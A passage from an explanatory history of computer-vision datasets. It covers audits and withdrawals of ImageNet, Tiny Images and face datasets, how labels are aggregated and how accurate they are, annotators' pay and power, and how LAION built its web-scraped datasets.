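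The counts are more trustworthy than the age and gender estimates, because the two programs agreed closely on how many people each category contained (correlation 0.97), less well on gender (0.72) and poorly on age (0.57). Prabhu and Birhane consider it scientifically flawed to infer gender from appearance, and they acknowledge the moral paradox of having used software that does so.

Prabhu and Birhane then searched for pictures that should never have been published. Using a program that scores images for sexual content, they identified five clothing categories to check, covering bikinis, miniskirts, brassieres and two kinds of swimsuit. Five volunteers went through about 7,000 pictures and listed 61 on which all five agreed. These included photographs taken up women's skirts, pornography, exposed genitals and pictures of sunbathers taken in secret. The "bikini" category alone contained 24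 of the 61. The true number is probably higher, because the volunteers checked only a handful of categories and left out any picture on which they disagreed. Prabhu and Birhane also found infants and children in at least 30 categories, including "crib", "bib" and "diaper".

The 61 voyeuristic pictures among ImageNet's 1.3 million matter to the women in them, even though they will hardly change what a model learns. Using a commercial service that searches the web for a face, Prabhu and Birhane easily traced people in such pictures to their real identities, including teachers, medical professionals and professors. They withheld the details to avoid drawing attention to anyone. Neither balanced data nor better labels would have helped these women, because the wrong was having the pictures at all. ImageNet's workers were the last people who could have kept the pictures out, but their instructions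 told them to click on every image that contained the object. Prabhu and Birhane argue that a line in the instructions about voyeuristic pictures would have caught these during labelling.

They suggest replacing such images in future with photographs of people who consent and are paid. They acknowledge that only wealthy institutions might be able to afford this, and that most of those who agreed might be people who needed the money.

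### 80 Million Tiny Images and its descendants

The audit had its quickest effect on 80 Million Tiny Images, which Antonio Torralba, Rob Fergus and William Freeman, at MIT and New York University, had built from WordNet, the same source as ImageNet. They entered WordNet's nouns into search engines, collected 79.3 million pictures and shrank each to 32 by 32 pixels. This automatic procedure kept WordNet's slurs. According to VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set*, nearly 2,000 images were labeled with the N-word, and other labels included "rape suspect" and "child molester".

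Within about a week of the audit's release, the three creators apologised and permanently withdrew the dataset. They explained in a statement, reprinted by The Next Web (2020), that it was too large, and its pictures too small, for people to inspect reliably. Size alone was not a decisive obstacle. At two images a second, the pace ImageNet's makers had once assumed for their own workers, one person would need about 15 months without a break, and a few dozen people could finish in a couple of months of ordinary working days. Checking the roughly 75,000 category names mentioned in Biometric Update's *MIT AI training dataset pulled down for racist, sexist, vulgar labels* would have been quicker still. The small pictures were the better reason, since people cannot certify an image as harmless if they cannot make out what its 1,024 pixels show. The creators went further than Prabhu and Birhane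 had asked, which was only to remove the offensive categories.

Tiny Images' creators also asked researchers to stop using the dataset and delete their copies. Part of it is still used as CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 pictures that is one of the most popular small benchmarks. CIFAR-10's makers had discarded the unreliable original labels and assigned new ones in ten categories, such as frogs, ships and trucks, so it did not inherit the slurs. This is a good reason to keep using it, and researchers did. Members of ImageNet's team used it as one of their benchmarks when they tested a new version of their data after the withdrawal. The case for keeping the related CIFAR-100 is weaker, because it has categories for babies, boys, girls, men and women, and relabeling the pictures does not mean that the people shown consented to their use.

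WordNet's vocabulary had also spread to other companies' data, which cleaning ImageNet did not change. Prabhu and Birhane found that Tencent ML-Images, the Chinese technology company's set of 18 million pictures, still used at least 315 of the categories that Yang's students had marked unsafe.

### Face datasets that stayed in circulation

The year before, criticism had led to the withdrawal of several face datasets. Microsoft had released MS-Celeb-1M in 2016 to advance face recognition. It held about 10 million pictures from the web of nearly 100,000 people, along with a list of a million people whose pictures researchers might gather. The artist and researcher Adam Harvey investigated it with Jules LaPlace. Harvey's *Microsoft Celeb* (2021) shows that the "celebrities" included journalists, academics and activists, some of them critics of surveillance. Trevor Paglen's name was on the list.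 Researchers at China's National University of Defense Technology had used the pictures, as had SenseTime, a company that supplied surveillance to the Chinese authorities.

Duke MTMC contained more than 14 hours of video recorded by cameras on Duke University's campus in 2014. Its makers wanted to track people as they moved from one camera to the next. They departed from the terms of their ethics approval by filming outdoors and releasing the data without protections.

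Both datasets went offline in the spring of 2019, after Harvey and LaPlace's findings and an investigation by the Financial Times. Carlo Tomasi, a Duke computer scientist who had helped make the university's dataset, apologised to everyone recorded and took full responsibility, according to The Duke Chronicle's *A Duke study recorded thousands of students’ faces* (2019). Microsoft gave two reasons, neither of which would lead a researcher with a copy to delete it. It told the Financial Times that a former employee had run the site for academic purposes, according to Fortune (2019), and said elsewhere that it had removed the data because the research challenge was over.

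Copies of MS-Celeb-1M spread quickly. DIGIT quoted Harvey as saying, "You can’t make a data set disappear." By 10 June 2019 the dataset was back on Academic Torrents, a file-sharing site, and people had downloaded it 44 times. In October a face-recognition contest at a leading computer-vision conference, with prize money from Huawei, offered entrants 25 gigabytes of cropped faces from the dataset. In November Microsoft researchers published a paper that used it, and they released a smaller version.

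Peng and colleagues measured how common this was. From a list of 54 datasets, they chose the two withdrawn ones and Labeled Faces in the Wild, a 2007 benchmark that its makers never withdrew. They gathered the papers that cited each dataset or a derivative, meaning a modified copy, an added set of labels or a model trained on the pictures. One of them then read a sample of 946 papers to see which had used the data.

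| | MS-Celeb-1M | Duke MTMC | Labeled Faces in the Wild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers citing the dataset or a derivative | 1,404 | 1,393 | 7,732 |
| Papers in the sample | 276 | 275 | 400 |
| Of these, papers that used the data | 179 | 114 | 152 |
| Uses in papers published in 2020 | 54 | 73 | – |

The sample included about a fifth of the papers on each withdrawn dataset, so the full figures for 2020 would be around 270 and 365. These are minimum estimates, because the researchers could not find every derivative. Published research therefore continued to use the data at a substantial rate. Withdrawal may still have had an effect, since nobody knows how many papers would have used the data if it had stayed online, and some of the 2020 papers must have begun before the spring of 2019.

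Most of the papers that used the Duke data after its removal relied on derived datasets. In an earlier count, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan found 135 such papers, at least 116 of which used a derived dataset. The most popular of these datasets was DukeMTMC-ReID, which contained images of people cropped from the video so that programs could learn to recognise the same person on different cameras. The cropping could be automated, and the result served surveillance research more directly than the original had. Tomasi, who had never worked on face recognition, apologised, but he could not withdraw files that other people were hosting.

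Trained models are even harder to withdraw than datasets, because they still work after the images are deleted. Peng and colleagues found 21 online repositories that offered models trained on MS-Celeb-1M, and 20 were still available after the dataset was withdrawn. Microsoft's licence had limited the dataset to non-commercial research, but only three of the 21 repositories kept that restriction, and the other 18 allowed commercial use. The licence disappeared with the website, so users could no longer look up the terms.

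Companies increasingly used Labeled Faces in the Wild, though its pictures stayed the same. Commercial systems produced three of the 38 results on its public ranking before 2014 and 41 of the 49 added after 2016. The best score on its easiest task rose from 84.5 per cent in 2010 to 99.9 per cent by 2019, and companies were advertising their results. That year its makers added a warning that nobody should use it to show that a product is ready for sale.

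Peng and colleagues recommend that dataset makers clearly announce a withdrawal wherever copies exist, and that conferences require authors to name their datasets and check whether any have been withdrawn. Conferences are well placed to enforce this because researchers have little reason to write papers that reviewers will reject. The rule would require researchers to cite datasets more clearly than they do now. Only six of the 60 papers the team checked included information on where to get the data, and in 42 of 446 citations the team could not tell which dataset the authors meant. The rule also would not affect companies that do not publish their research.

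### Deletion and the evidence

Crawford and Paglen object to deleting datasets. They write that the pictures have already shaped systems used in hiring, policing and airports, and that once a dataset disappears, nobody can examine its labels or trace a product's faults back to them. Prabhu and Birhane could count the people in ImageNet because it was public, but they could not do the same with JFT-300M, Google's private collection of more than 300 million images. If criticism leads only to deletion, companies have another reason to keep their data secret.

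Crawford and Paglen ask for ways to let researchers study data such as covert photographs without repeating the harm. They do not say that a dataset of such photographs should stay on an open website, and the objection does not show that it should. Yang's team offers a partial model, having withdrawn the unsafe categories and published their identifiers so that anyone can study the vocabulary without seeing the people. For the pictures, Peng and colleagues suggest that owners decide on access requests case by case, as at least one social-science project already does. This would preserve the evidence, but the owner would choose who may criticise the dataset.

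### ImageNet after the repair

The first changes were due by the end of 2019, but the revised full dataset is dated winter 2021. According to ImageNet's website, the team has removed 2,702 categories of people from it and kept 130, which is 28 fewer than the paper recommended. The 1,000 contest categories are unchanged.

In October 2019, before Prabhu and Birhane published their audit, the team also announced a plan to protect the privacy of bystanders in the contest pictures. It has since marked every face it could find and made a version with the faces blurred. VentureBeat's *ImageNet creators find blurring faces for privacy has a minimal impact* reports that 17 per cent of the pictures contain a face, nearly three times the share that Prabhu and Birhane's software had detected. The share is over 90 per cent in categories such as "volleyball" and "military uniform".

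*A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* reports that models trained on pictures with blurred faces lost at most 0.68 percentage points of overall accuracy and adapted to four other tasks as well as before. Errors rose for objects often found near faces, such as masks and harmonicas. The result undercuts the claim that a benchmark for recognising objects needs pictures of identifiable people. But bodies, clothes and surroundings remain visible in the new version, and people who downloaded the original pictures during the previous decade may still have them.

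## 2020 to 2026: who labels images, and what dataset makers value

ImageNet's makers deleted categories and blurred faces, but the labels on the remaining pictures still depend on the votes of online workers. From about 2020, researchers studied how projects turn such votes into labels, whose instructions the workers follow, and what the scientists who build datasets value.

### From many votes to one label

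People often label the same picture differently, but a supervised model usually needs a single label. The simplest solution is a majority vote, which keeps the label most people chose. ImageNet's makers used a version of this, collecting more votes for harder concepts.

Other projects give reliable annotators more weight. If a question has two possible answers, equally likely beforehand, and annotators make mistakes independently, the best weight for the vote of an annotator who is right with probability *a* is ln[*a*/(1 − *a*)]. Suppose one annotator who is right 90 per cent of the time says "cat", and two who are right 60 per cent of the time say "not a cat". The vote for "cat" has a weight of 2.20, and the two votes against it have a combined weight of 0.81. The weighted vote gives "cat", which has an 80 per cent chance of being correct, although most of the annotators disagreed.

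Nobody knows *a* in advance, so the statisticians Dawid and Skene proposed in 1979 to estimate it from the annotators' answers. A program starts with the majority's labels, counts how often each annotator matched them, recalculates the labels with weights based on those counts, and repeats until the labels stop changing. The method suits tasks in which every annotator could see the right answer but some click carelessly.

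People can also disagree because their experience differs. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers on annotation, including research on street safety in which men missed risks that women faced. Suppose 60 men and 40 women look at a photograph of a street at night and say whether it looks safe to walk down. The table compares two invented outcomes.

| | Men who say "safe" | Women who say "safe" | Everyone | Majority label |
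|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women disagree | 60 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 60 of 100 | safe |
| Everyone is equally unsure | 36 of 60 | 24 of 40 | 60 of 100 | safe |

The majority label is the same in both cases. In the first, majority voting discards 40 answers and the fact that they all came from women. If the project had hired 40 men and 60 women with the same opinions, the label would have been "unsafe". A model that learned to label such streets "safe" would score 100 per cent on test data labelled this way, though every woman in the group would think it wrong.

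If the makers publish the 60–40 split, users can see that people disagree about the picture, and they can train a model on the split itself. If *p* is the model's probability for "safe", the usual training penalty for the single label "safe" falls from 0.51 at *p* = 0.6 to 0.01 at *p* = 0.99, which pushes the model towards certainty. With the split as the target, the penalty is −0.6 log *p* − 0.4 log(1 − *p*), which is lowest, at 0.67, when *p* is 0.6 and rises to 1.85 when *p* is 0.99. The developer of a walking app could then decide how many objections are enough to route people elsewhere, a decision the majority vote would already have made. But users cannot distinguish the two rows of the table by the split alone. For that, the makers have to keep each person's answer together with some information about the person.

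Weighting votes by annotators' estimated reliability can make things worse. Suppose the men and women agree about 70 of 100 streets and disagree as above on the other 30. The majority label always matches the men's answer, so the program estimates that women are right 70 per cent of the time and men, say, 99 per cent. A man's vote then has a weight of 4.6 and a woman's 0.85, so on a later picture one man would outvote five women. Careless annotators would deserve a low weight, but they would not all give the same unusual answer. The method does not account for this shared pattern because it assumes that people's mistakes are unrelated.

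Munir and colleagues describe a test of jury learning, a method that lets a developer choose the people, or "jury", whose judgements a model should reproduce. Changing the jury altered 14 per cent of the model's decisions about whether something was toxic. Most decisions therefore did not depend on who sat on the jury, and decisions about pictures of everyday objects would probably depend on it even less.

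### Mistakes in ImageNet's labels

The contest version of ImageNet mostly shows animals and objects, so one might expect little disagreement about its labels. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) reports a search for wrong labels in the test data of ten popular datasets. The researchers had a model predict labels for pictures it had not trained on, and calculated its average confidence in each label across the pictures that had that label. If pictures labelled "lynx" got an average probability of 0.6 for that label, a picture labelled "cat" that got 0.7 for "lynx" was suspect. People then checked the suspect pictures.

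On average, at least 3.3 per cent of the labels were wrong. In ImageNet's validation set, 50,000 pictures commonly used for testing, 2,916 labels were wrong, or 6 per cent. These are minimum estimates because nobody checked the pictures that the model had not flagged. Correcting or removing the bad labels did not change how models ranked on the benchmark.

ImageNet's labelling errors are less of a concern for researchers who use it to compare models than for those who rely on the scores themselves. According to *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024), the largest models tend to reproduce systematic labelling errors. If the dataset's makers mislabelled a species in the same way in the training and test pictures, a model that learns the mistake gets a higher score.

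The same paper describes how researchers and ecologists checked 13,450 validation pictures in 269 categories, mostly of wild animals. They found that 12 per cent of the labels were wrong, and in some categories more than 90 per cent. The independent check of the original ImageNet, which also included some mammal categories, had found 99.7 per cent of the pictures correctly labelled. The two checks covered different pictures, but the ecologists' expertise probably explains much of the gap, since a person who cannot tell two similar species apart will not notice when one is labelled as the other.

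More votes from untrained people would not fix this. If only 40 per cent of annotators can identify an animal and the rest all make the same mistake, a majority vote among three annotators is right 35 per cent of the time, and among eleven only 25 per cent. These are plain mistakes that a project can fix by paying someone who knows the animals.

Other faults come from the list of categories or the format. The ecologists found many categories ambiguous or overlapping. The contest list has both "sunglass" and "sunglasses", for example, and no expert could say which is right for a given picture. Merging them would solve the problem. Paullada and colleagues discuss a 2020 study in which Dimitris Tsipras and others trace further problems to the rule of one label per picture. Workers had confirmed that an object was present, so the label sometimes names something in the background while a larger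 object has no label. Allowing several labels per picture would remove most of these problems.

Better checking, a tidier list and a more flexible format could fix most of the problems these studies found with the contest's animals and objects, but they cannot settle whether a street looks safe. Some cases fall in between, where people disagree because some of them lack information. Munir and colleagues cite research on hate speech in conflict zones, where annotators disagreed about as many as 71 per cent of cases until local experts discussed them and explained the context. Discussion is therefore a rough test of why people disagree. Disagreement that disappears once people share what they know came partly from ignorance, while any that remains is more likely to reflect real differences of experience or values. However, a minority may also give in to pressure from the group.

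### Whose instructions annotators follow

Earlier research had mostly blamed biased labels on annotators' personal views. To investigate this, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020), in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, spent several weeks in 2019 at two companies that label images for other firms. In Buenos Aires, about 200 people worked in an office for $1.70 an hour, then the legal minimum. Most were young and from very poor neighbourhoods. The company in Sofia had three salaried staff and about 60 freelancers, who were refugees and migrants from the Middle East and were paid by the picture. The researchers watched the work, sometimes took part, and held 24 interviews. They also spoke to managers of annotation companies in Iraq, Kenya and India, and to staff at a computer-vision company in Berlin that buys labels.

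One client of the Sofia company wanted labelled faces for a face-recognition model on mobile phones. It emailed the annotators instructions to draw a box around each face and record the person's sex, an age band and one of seven ethnicities: Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino or Afroamerican. The list had no category for Middle Eastern people, although about 98 per cent of the company's workers were refugees from that region. Ali, the annotator who managed the project, told the researchers that the work was easy and that nobody had asked him any questions about it. The founder said that when in doubt, the company followed the client's interpretation.

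In Buenos Aires, a company choosing between annotation firms asked for a count of the vehicles in a petrol station's camera footage and let the annotators choose the categories. They began with cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans, then wondered whether an SUV was a car and whether police cars needed their own category. Even with this freedom, they tried to work out what the client would want, and the quality analyst described imagining herself in the client's place.

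Miceli and colleagues conclude that the interests of clients and managers strongly shape labels, while annotators mostly follow instructions rather than their own views. Annotators usually passed questions up to their superiors, and the client had the final say. Managers at several companies defined quality as doing what the client expected. Annotators often welcomed clear instructions because deadlines were short and ambiguous tasks took longer.

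The fieldwork shows that these annotators had little discretion, but it doesn't measure how much the instructions changed the labels. That would require giving the same pictures to several teams with different instructions. Miceli and colleagues chose companies with clear hierarchies because these made decisions easier to trace, so their findings may not hold for online marketplaces, where workers have no supervisor to ask. Annotators who found the age and ethnicity labels obvious may have shared the client's assumptions, in which case the interviews can't separate the influence of the instructions from that of the annotators' own views.

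The finding still matters when choosing a remedy, because training Ali's team to recognise their own prejudices would not have added an eighth ethnicity to the list. Miceli and colleagues want clients to record who chose the categories, whose product the labels are for and who settled disputes. Datasheets already include questions about how a dataset's makers labelled it, and these additions would cover who had the power to decide.

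### Pay and the choice of annotators

*Whose Ground Truth?* (2021), by Denton, Díaz and colleagues at Google and its sister company Jigsaw, surveys earlier research and considers annotators' identity and pay together. People who post tasks online usually choose workers by their past performance and treat those with good scores as interchangeable. But knowledge of a place or a community can be expertise too. In one study the survey cites, annotators needed to know the local language and gang activity to recognise signs of coming violence in Twitter images posted by young people involved with gangs in Chicago.

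The US minimum wage does not cover online annotators because the law treats them as independent contractors. Denton and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Janine Berg in which workers spent 18 unpaid minutes, for example looking for tasks, for every hour of paid work. A task that pays $6 an hour therefore brings in about $4.60 for each hour worked. In the same study, 94 per cent of workers had done work that a client rejected or did not pay for. Clients may keep the data from such work.

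The threat of rejection can distort the labels too. Munir and colleagues describe workers in poorer countries who suppress their own view and guess what the client wants because they fear losing their pay. In the street example, some of the 40 women might answer "safe" for this reason, and their disagreement would never be recorded. Publishing every individual answer helps only if annotators could answer honestly without risking their pay.

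Pay was still low a decade after Berg's study. Fairwork, a research project that rates employers in the online economy, assessed 16 platforms for online work in 2025 and found that only four paid at least the local minimum wage. *Can Data Work be Reparative?* (Chandhiramowuli, Wang and Taylor, 2026) cites this figure in a study of Tattle, an Indian group that tried to do better. Tattle builds datasets on online abuse together with people who have experienced it or who help its victims, and the lead researcher worked with the group from April to December 2024. The researchers call such work reparative if it gives something back to people whom existing systems have harmed or ignored.

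For one project, 23 social workers, journalists, psychologists and others wrote 2,000 Hindi prompts for testing whether chatbots respond safely to hate and to questions about sex crimes. They worked in small groups over six 90-minute online workshops, with access to counselling. Tattle paid 1,200 rupees (about $13.50) an hour, roughly ten times the usual rate in India, and later shared out the money left in the budget. Unlike the annotators in Sofia, contributors could also change the categories. For another dataset, a list of slurs, they proposed adding the label "profession" because some slurs against women also demean sex workers.

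Tattle's projects dealt with text and were much smaller than ImageNet, but its rates give an idea of what better pay would cost. ImageNet's makers first estimated that checking the images would take 600 million seconds, or about 167,000 hours. That would cost about $280,000 at the Buenos Aires wage and about $2.25 million at Tattle's rate. A large technology company could afford the higher figure, but few university laboratories could. Tattle got its project funded only as a pilot and believed it was too expensive to win larger contracts.

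Tattle found it harder to share control of the data than to pay contributors well. It wanted them to help decide, for instance, whether social media companies could use the list of slurs for free. Most left such decisions to Tattle, and some, who faced physical violence in their work, thought online abuse was a lesser problem. Several thought it was unfair to give the data away but would accept this if it protected people. An organisation that wants annotators to govern a dataset may therefore have to pay them for that work too.

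### What dataset makers value

Most of the people who design datasets are researchers, and a group at Google set out to study them. In *Bringing the People Back In*, Denton, Hanna and colleagues (2020) compare benchmark datasets to infrastructure, which people build on without thinking about who made it and why. They propose to study the history of these datasets by asking how makers explain their decisions, under what circumstances a benchmark came about, how it gained its authority, and how researchers collect and label data today. The paper is a research plan and has no sample of its own, but members of the group soon investigated two of these four questions.

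In 2021, Morgan Klaus Scheuerman, Emily Denton and Alex Hanna studied 114 publications that introduced computer-vision datasets, sampled from a collection of about 500 datasets. They coded what each publication disclosed about collecting pictures, labelling them and treating the people involved. They found that dataset makers valued efficiency over care, general-purpose datasets over datasets for a particular setting, and impartiality over an account of who was judging and from what position. The makers also gave work on models more credit than work on data.

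ImageNet, a general-purpose dataset that online workers checked by vote, fits the pattern well. But papers are an imperfect record of what their authors care about. Conference papers are short, and a team that treated its annotators well may have left this out to make room for results. The omission does suggest that the authors did not expect reviewers to ask about it.

In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) used the Papers With Code index to trace 43,140 uses of 1,933 datasets in 26,535 papers. More than half of the uses involved datasets from twelve institutions, mostly elite universities and companies in the West.

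They also measured how strongly the researchers on each task, such as face recognition, concentrate on a few datasets. For this they used the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. If papers on a task use *n* datasets, and *x*ᵢ is the number of uses of dataset *i*, the version they used is

*G* = *n*/(*n* − 1) × Σᵢ Σⱼ |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| / (2*n*²*x̄*),

where *x̄* is the average number of uses. *G* is 0 if researchers use all the datasets equally and 1 if they use only one. Four datasets with 70, 10, 10 and 10 uses give *G* = 0.60, which was the median for a task in 2020. After allowing for the size and age of the tasks, Koch and colleagues estimate that concentration rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020.

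Researchers often use datasets made for other tasks. In half of computer-vision tasks, at least 71.9 per cent of dataset uses involved data made for another task. The equivalent figure for language tasks was 27.4 per cent. Only 7.49 per cent of papers on generating images tested their models on a dataset made for image generation. In face recognition, four of the eight leading datasets were funded only by companies, the US military or the Chinese government, and those four accounted for about a third of dataset uses. One of them was MS-Celeb-1M, which Microsoft had withdrawn.

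Koch and colleagues do not treat concentration as proof of harm, since a dataset can be popular because it is good, and some data, such as medical records, are available to only a few institutions. Their count depends on an index compiled by volunteers and automatic searches, though the papers it omits tend to have little influence. The result bears on the common proposal that conferences should reward researchers for building new datasets. On most tasks, researchers had already created more datasets than they borrowed, but they used the new ones less than the borrowed ones. Koch and colleagues therefore also want funders to pay people at poorer institutions to build good datasets. Paying annotators better would increase the need for this funding, because it would make datasets more expensive to build.

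### The case for shared labels

The practices that these researchers criticise also made progress measurable. Koch and colleagues recount that US government funders brought benchmarks into the field after support for AI research collapsed in the "AI winter" of the 1980s, because they wanted to know what their grants were achieving. A shared dataset lets a small laboratory test an idea without paying for its own annotation, and lets researchers agree on whether a method works without waiting for slower judgements such as peer review.

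Comparing models requires consistent labels. If each laboratory used its own annotators, a model's score might rise two points because the annotators had changed. The steep fall in error rates on ImageNet is meaningful because every team was scored against the same labels. The founder of the Sofia company defended standard instructions on similar grounds. Two people will outline the same dent in a car differently, and a model trained on inconsistent outlines will learn less about dents.

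This is a strong argument for agreeing on a single label where a task has a right answer, or where researchers only need to rank models. The ranking of models on ImageNet held up after researchers corrected thousands of labels, so the benchmark served its main purpose despite the errors. The argument is weaker for judgements such as whether a street looks safe, because consistent labels may reflect only one group's view.

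Dataset makers who collect several votes on each image can publish the votes alongside the majority label, as the 2021 survey by Denton and colleagues recommends. The benchmark would then show where annotators disagreed. Researchers could still rank models by the majority label, and product developers could look at the votes. The extra cost is small because the makers have already paid for the answers. If they also publish details about each annotator, they must make sure that nobody can identify individuals in a small group.

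### Models as annotators

Munir and colleagues describe a change that complicates this advice. Increasingly, a model proposes the label and a person only confirms or rejects it. The model is much cheaper than a team of annotators and labels far more images than people could, so people can check only a sample of its output. A model trained on experts' labels may also recognise animals better than an untrained worker.

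People who check labels suggested by a model are at risk of anchoring, which means staying close to a suggestion they have already seen. Several of the studies that Munir and colleagues reviewed found that workers are more likely to confirm a plausible suggestion than to do the extra work of disagreeing. If each checker accepts a wrong but plausible label 60 per cent of the time, a majority vote of eleven checkers is more likely to accept it than a majority vote of three. A project can measure the effect by asking some annotators to label a random sample before they see the model's answer, and comparing their labels with the checkers'.

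A model trained on majority labels can also hide disagreement. It will tend to give the majority's answer, so asking it a hundred times does not replace asking a hundred people. Munir and colleagues cite studies in which language models judged subtle sexism more as a manager might than as the person affected would, and underestimated the hostility that disabled people recognised in remarks. Munir and colleagues recommend that people from the communities concerned have the final say on such labels.

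The review is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does. It covers 346 papers, selected from 30,897 at seven conferences because annotation was a substantial part of the work. Of these, 256 came from three conferences on human–computer interaction and the fairness of computer systems, where researchers are especially likely to study such problems. Only 18 came from NeurIPS, the one general machine-learning conference in the review, so the sample provides little evidence about routine practice among the engineers who train models.

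## 2021 to 2026: datasets scraped from the web replace hand labelling

The makers of the largest image datasets stopped asking annotators to label pictures or check a model's suggestions. They collect pictures and the attached text from web pages, then use a program to filter the pairs. These web-scale datasets contain hundreds of millions of examples or more, with little or no hand labelling. LAION, a German non-profit, released the best-known public ones, and developers used them to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion.

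### How LAION built its datasets

LAION wanted a public counterpart to the data behind CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has two parts, one for pictures and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of several hundred numbers called an embedding. OpenAI trained it on 400 million captioned pictures. Training adjusts the model so that a picture's embedding points in a similar direction to the embedding of its own caption and in a different direction from those of other pictures' captions.

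CLIP can sort pictures into categories that nobody trained it to recognise. To decide whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog, it compares the photograph with the texts "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog" and picks the closer match. CLIP correctly labelled 76.2 per cent of ImageNet's test pictures this way. The previous best result without training on ImageNet's labels was 11.5 per cent.

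OpenAI published the model but kept the data private. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains that OpenAI searched for pairs whose text matched one of about 500,000 queries and took up to 20,000 pairs for each.

LAION started instead from Common Crawl, a public archive that adds copies of about three billion web pages roughly every month. As Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021), in *LAION-400M*, describe, a program searched the pages for images with alt text, a description that a web author can attach for browsers that cannot show the picture and for software that reads pages aloud to blind people. It downloaded each picture and discarded pairs with fewer than five characters of text or less than five kilobytes of image. It then used CLIP to calculate an embedding *u* for the picture and *v* for the text, and measured how closely they pointed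 in the same direction by their cosine similarity,

cos(*u*, *v*) = Σᵢ *u*ᵢ*v*ᵢ / (√Σᵢ *u*ᵢ² × √Σᵢ *v*ᵢ²).

The result is 1 if the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. LAION dropped every pair that scored below 0.3. The table shows an invented example with three numbers per embedding.

| | Embedding | Length | Σᵢ *u*ᵢ*v*ᵢ | Cosine similarity | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
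| Picture | (1, 2, 2) | 3 | | | |
| Caption A | (2, 6, −3) | 7 | 8 | 8/21 = 0.38 | keep |
| Caption B | (6, 2, −3) | 7 | 4 | 4/21 = 0.19 | drop |

Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) repeated the procedure on a larger scale in *LAION-5B*, with a threshold of 0.28 for English captions and 0.26 for all others. The filter removed about 90 per cent of 50 billion candidates and left 5.85 billion pairs, of which 2.32 billion had English captions. LAION publishes links to the pictures, not the pictures themselves.

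One person working without a break at ImageNet's planned pace of two images a second would need almost 800 years to look at 50 billion candidate images. LAION told donors that $5,000 would pay for at least another billion image-text pairs.

### Who chooses the labels

Unlike ImageNet, LAION has no list of categories, so nobody had to decide whether "debtor" belongs in an image dataset. Each picture's label is the alt text its web author wrote. Some authors describe the picture for blind readers, while others add keywords for search engines. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of the million most popular websites, in which 22.1 per cent of home-page images had no alt text and 10.9 per cent of those with alt text had something uninformative, such as "blank".

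CLIP's score replaces the annotators' votes. LAION's team set the minimum score after inspecting examples. The score depends on what CLIP learned from OpenAI's private data, so OpenAI's choice of pictures and captions influences which pairs enter LAION's public dataset. In its documentation for CLIP, OpenAI had ruled out any deployed use of the model.

Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, wrote two captions for a well-known photograph of the astronaut Eileen Collins and scored them with CLIP. The caption calling it a portrait of an astronaut with the American flag scored 0.28, and the one describing a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit with the flag scored 0.31. A filter with a threshold of 0.3 would drop the accurate caption and keep the sexist one.

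The example is ambiguous because the second caption also mentions the smile and the orange suit, which are visible in the picture and may have raised its score. A fair test would change only the word "astronaut". Birhane and colleagues invented the captions to show how easily such cases arise, and did not measure how often they occur on real web pages.

Supporters of web-scale data argue that caption errors matter little in a large enough dataset, which is true of random errors but not of systematic ones. If one caption in ten is wrong but the wrong words have nothing in common, the right word for a cat will still stand out, and more so with more data. But if web authors call one female doctor in five a "nurse", that share will be the same in a thousand pictures and in a billion, and a model will learn it.

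The method worked by the usual measure, accuracy on ImageNet. Schuhmann and colleagues' largest model trained on LAION-400M reached 72.8 per cent, compared with 75.6 per cent for OpenAI's model of the same design. Training on the 2.32 billion English pairs raised accuracy to 75.2 per cent.

### What the 2021 audit found

LAION had put a search page online with its first dataset. Birhane and colleagues searched it for ordinary words for women, nationalities and family members, and many of the searches returned pornography, including depictions of rape. Because the search program might have caused these results, they also checked all 413.9 million image-caption pairs, counting a pair as suspect if its caption or web address contained one of seven words, such as "porn" or "sex".

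| Word in the caption | Pairs | Suspect pairs | Suspect pairs that LAION had tagged as unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desi (South Asian) | 34,516 | 34.1% | 164 of 11,782 |
| Latina | 37,769 | 28.2% | 918 of 10,658 |
| Nun | 16,766 | 16.4% | 273 of 2,761 |

The shares are rough, because the seven words included "hot" and "adult", which also appear in innocent captions. Even so, they contrast sharply with LAION's estimate, based on its own tags, that less than 1 per cent of the whole dataset was unsafe. That estimate may have been roughly right on average, even though a third of the pictures under one ethnic label came with such words. A model trained on these pairs will associate "Latina" with pornography, a representational harm that a check of the overall percentage would miss.

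LAION responded by improving its tags for the next dataset, in which it marked 3 per cent of pictures as unsafe. It left these pictures in so that users could decide what to exclude. LAION also recommended using the data only for academic research, but the companies behind popular image generators did not follow that advice.

### Hateful captions in a larger dataset

In *Into the LAION's Den*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) tested whether hateful captions were more common in LAION-5B than in the smaller LAION-400M. They sampled 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from the English part of LAION-5B, and ran them through a program that scores text for hateful, targeted and aggressive speech. They counted a caption as hateful if any of the three scores exceeded 0.5.

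The share of such captions was 0.298 per cent in the smaller dataset and 0.344 per cent in the larger one, an increase of about 15 per cent. The paper's headline figure of nearly 12 per cent is more cautious because it compares the highest plausible value for the smaller dataset with the lowest for the larger one. At these rates, the larger dataset would contain about 8 million such captions and the smaller one 1.2 million.

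The samples are large enough to rule out chance, but they don't show that the dataset's size caused the increase. LAION had also lowered its threshold for how closely captions had to match their pictures, from 0.3 to 0.28. Birhane and colleagues mention this as a possible cause, and also suggest that LAION may have drawn on worse parts of Common Crawl. Applying the old threshold to the larger dataset would test whether the lower threshold was responsible.

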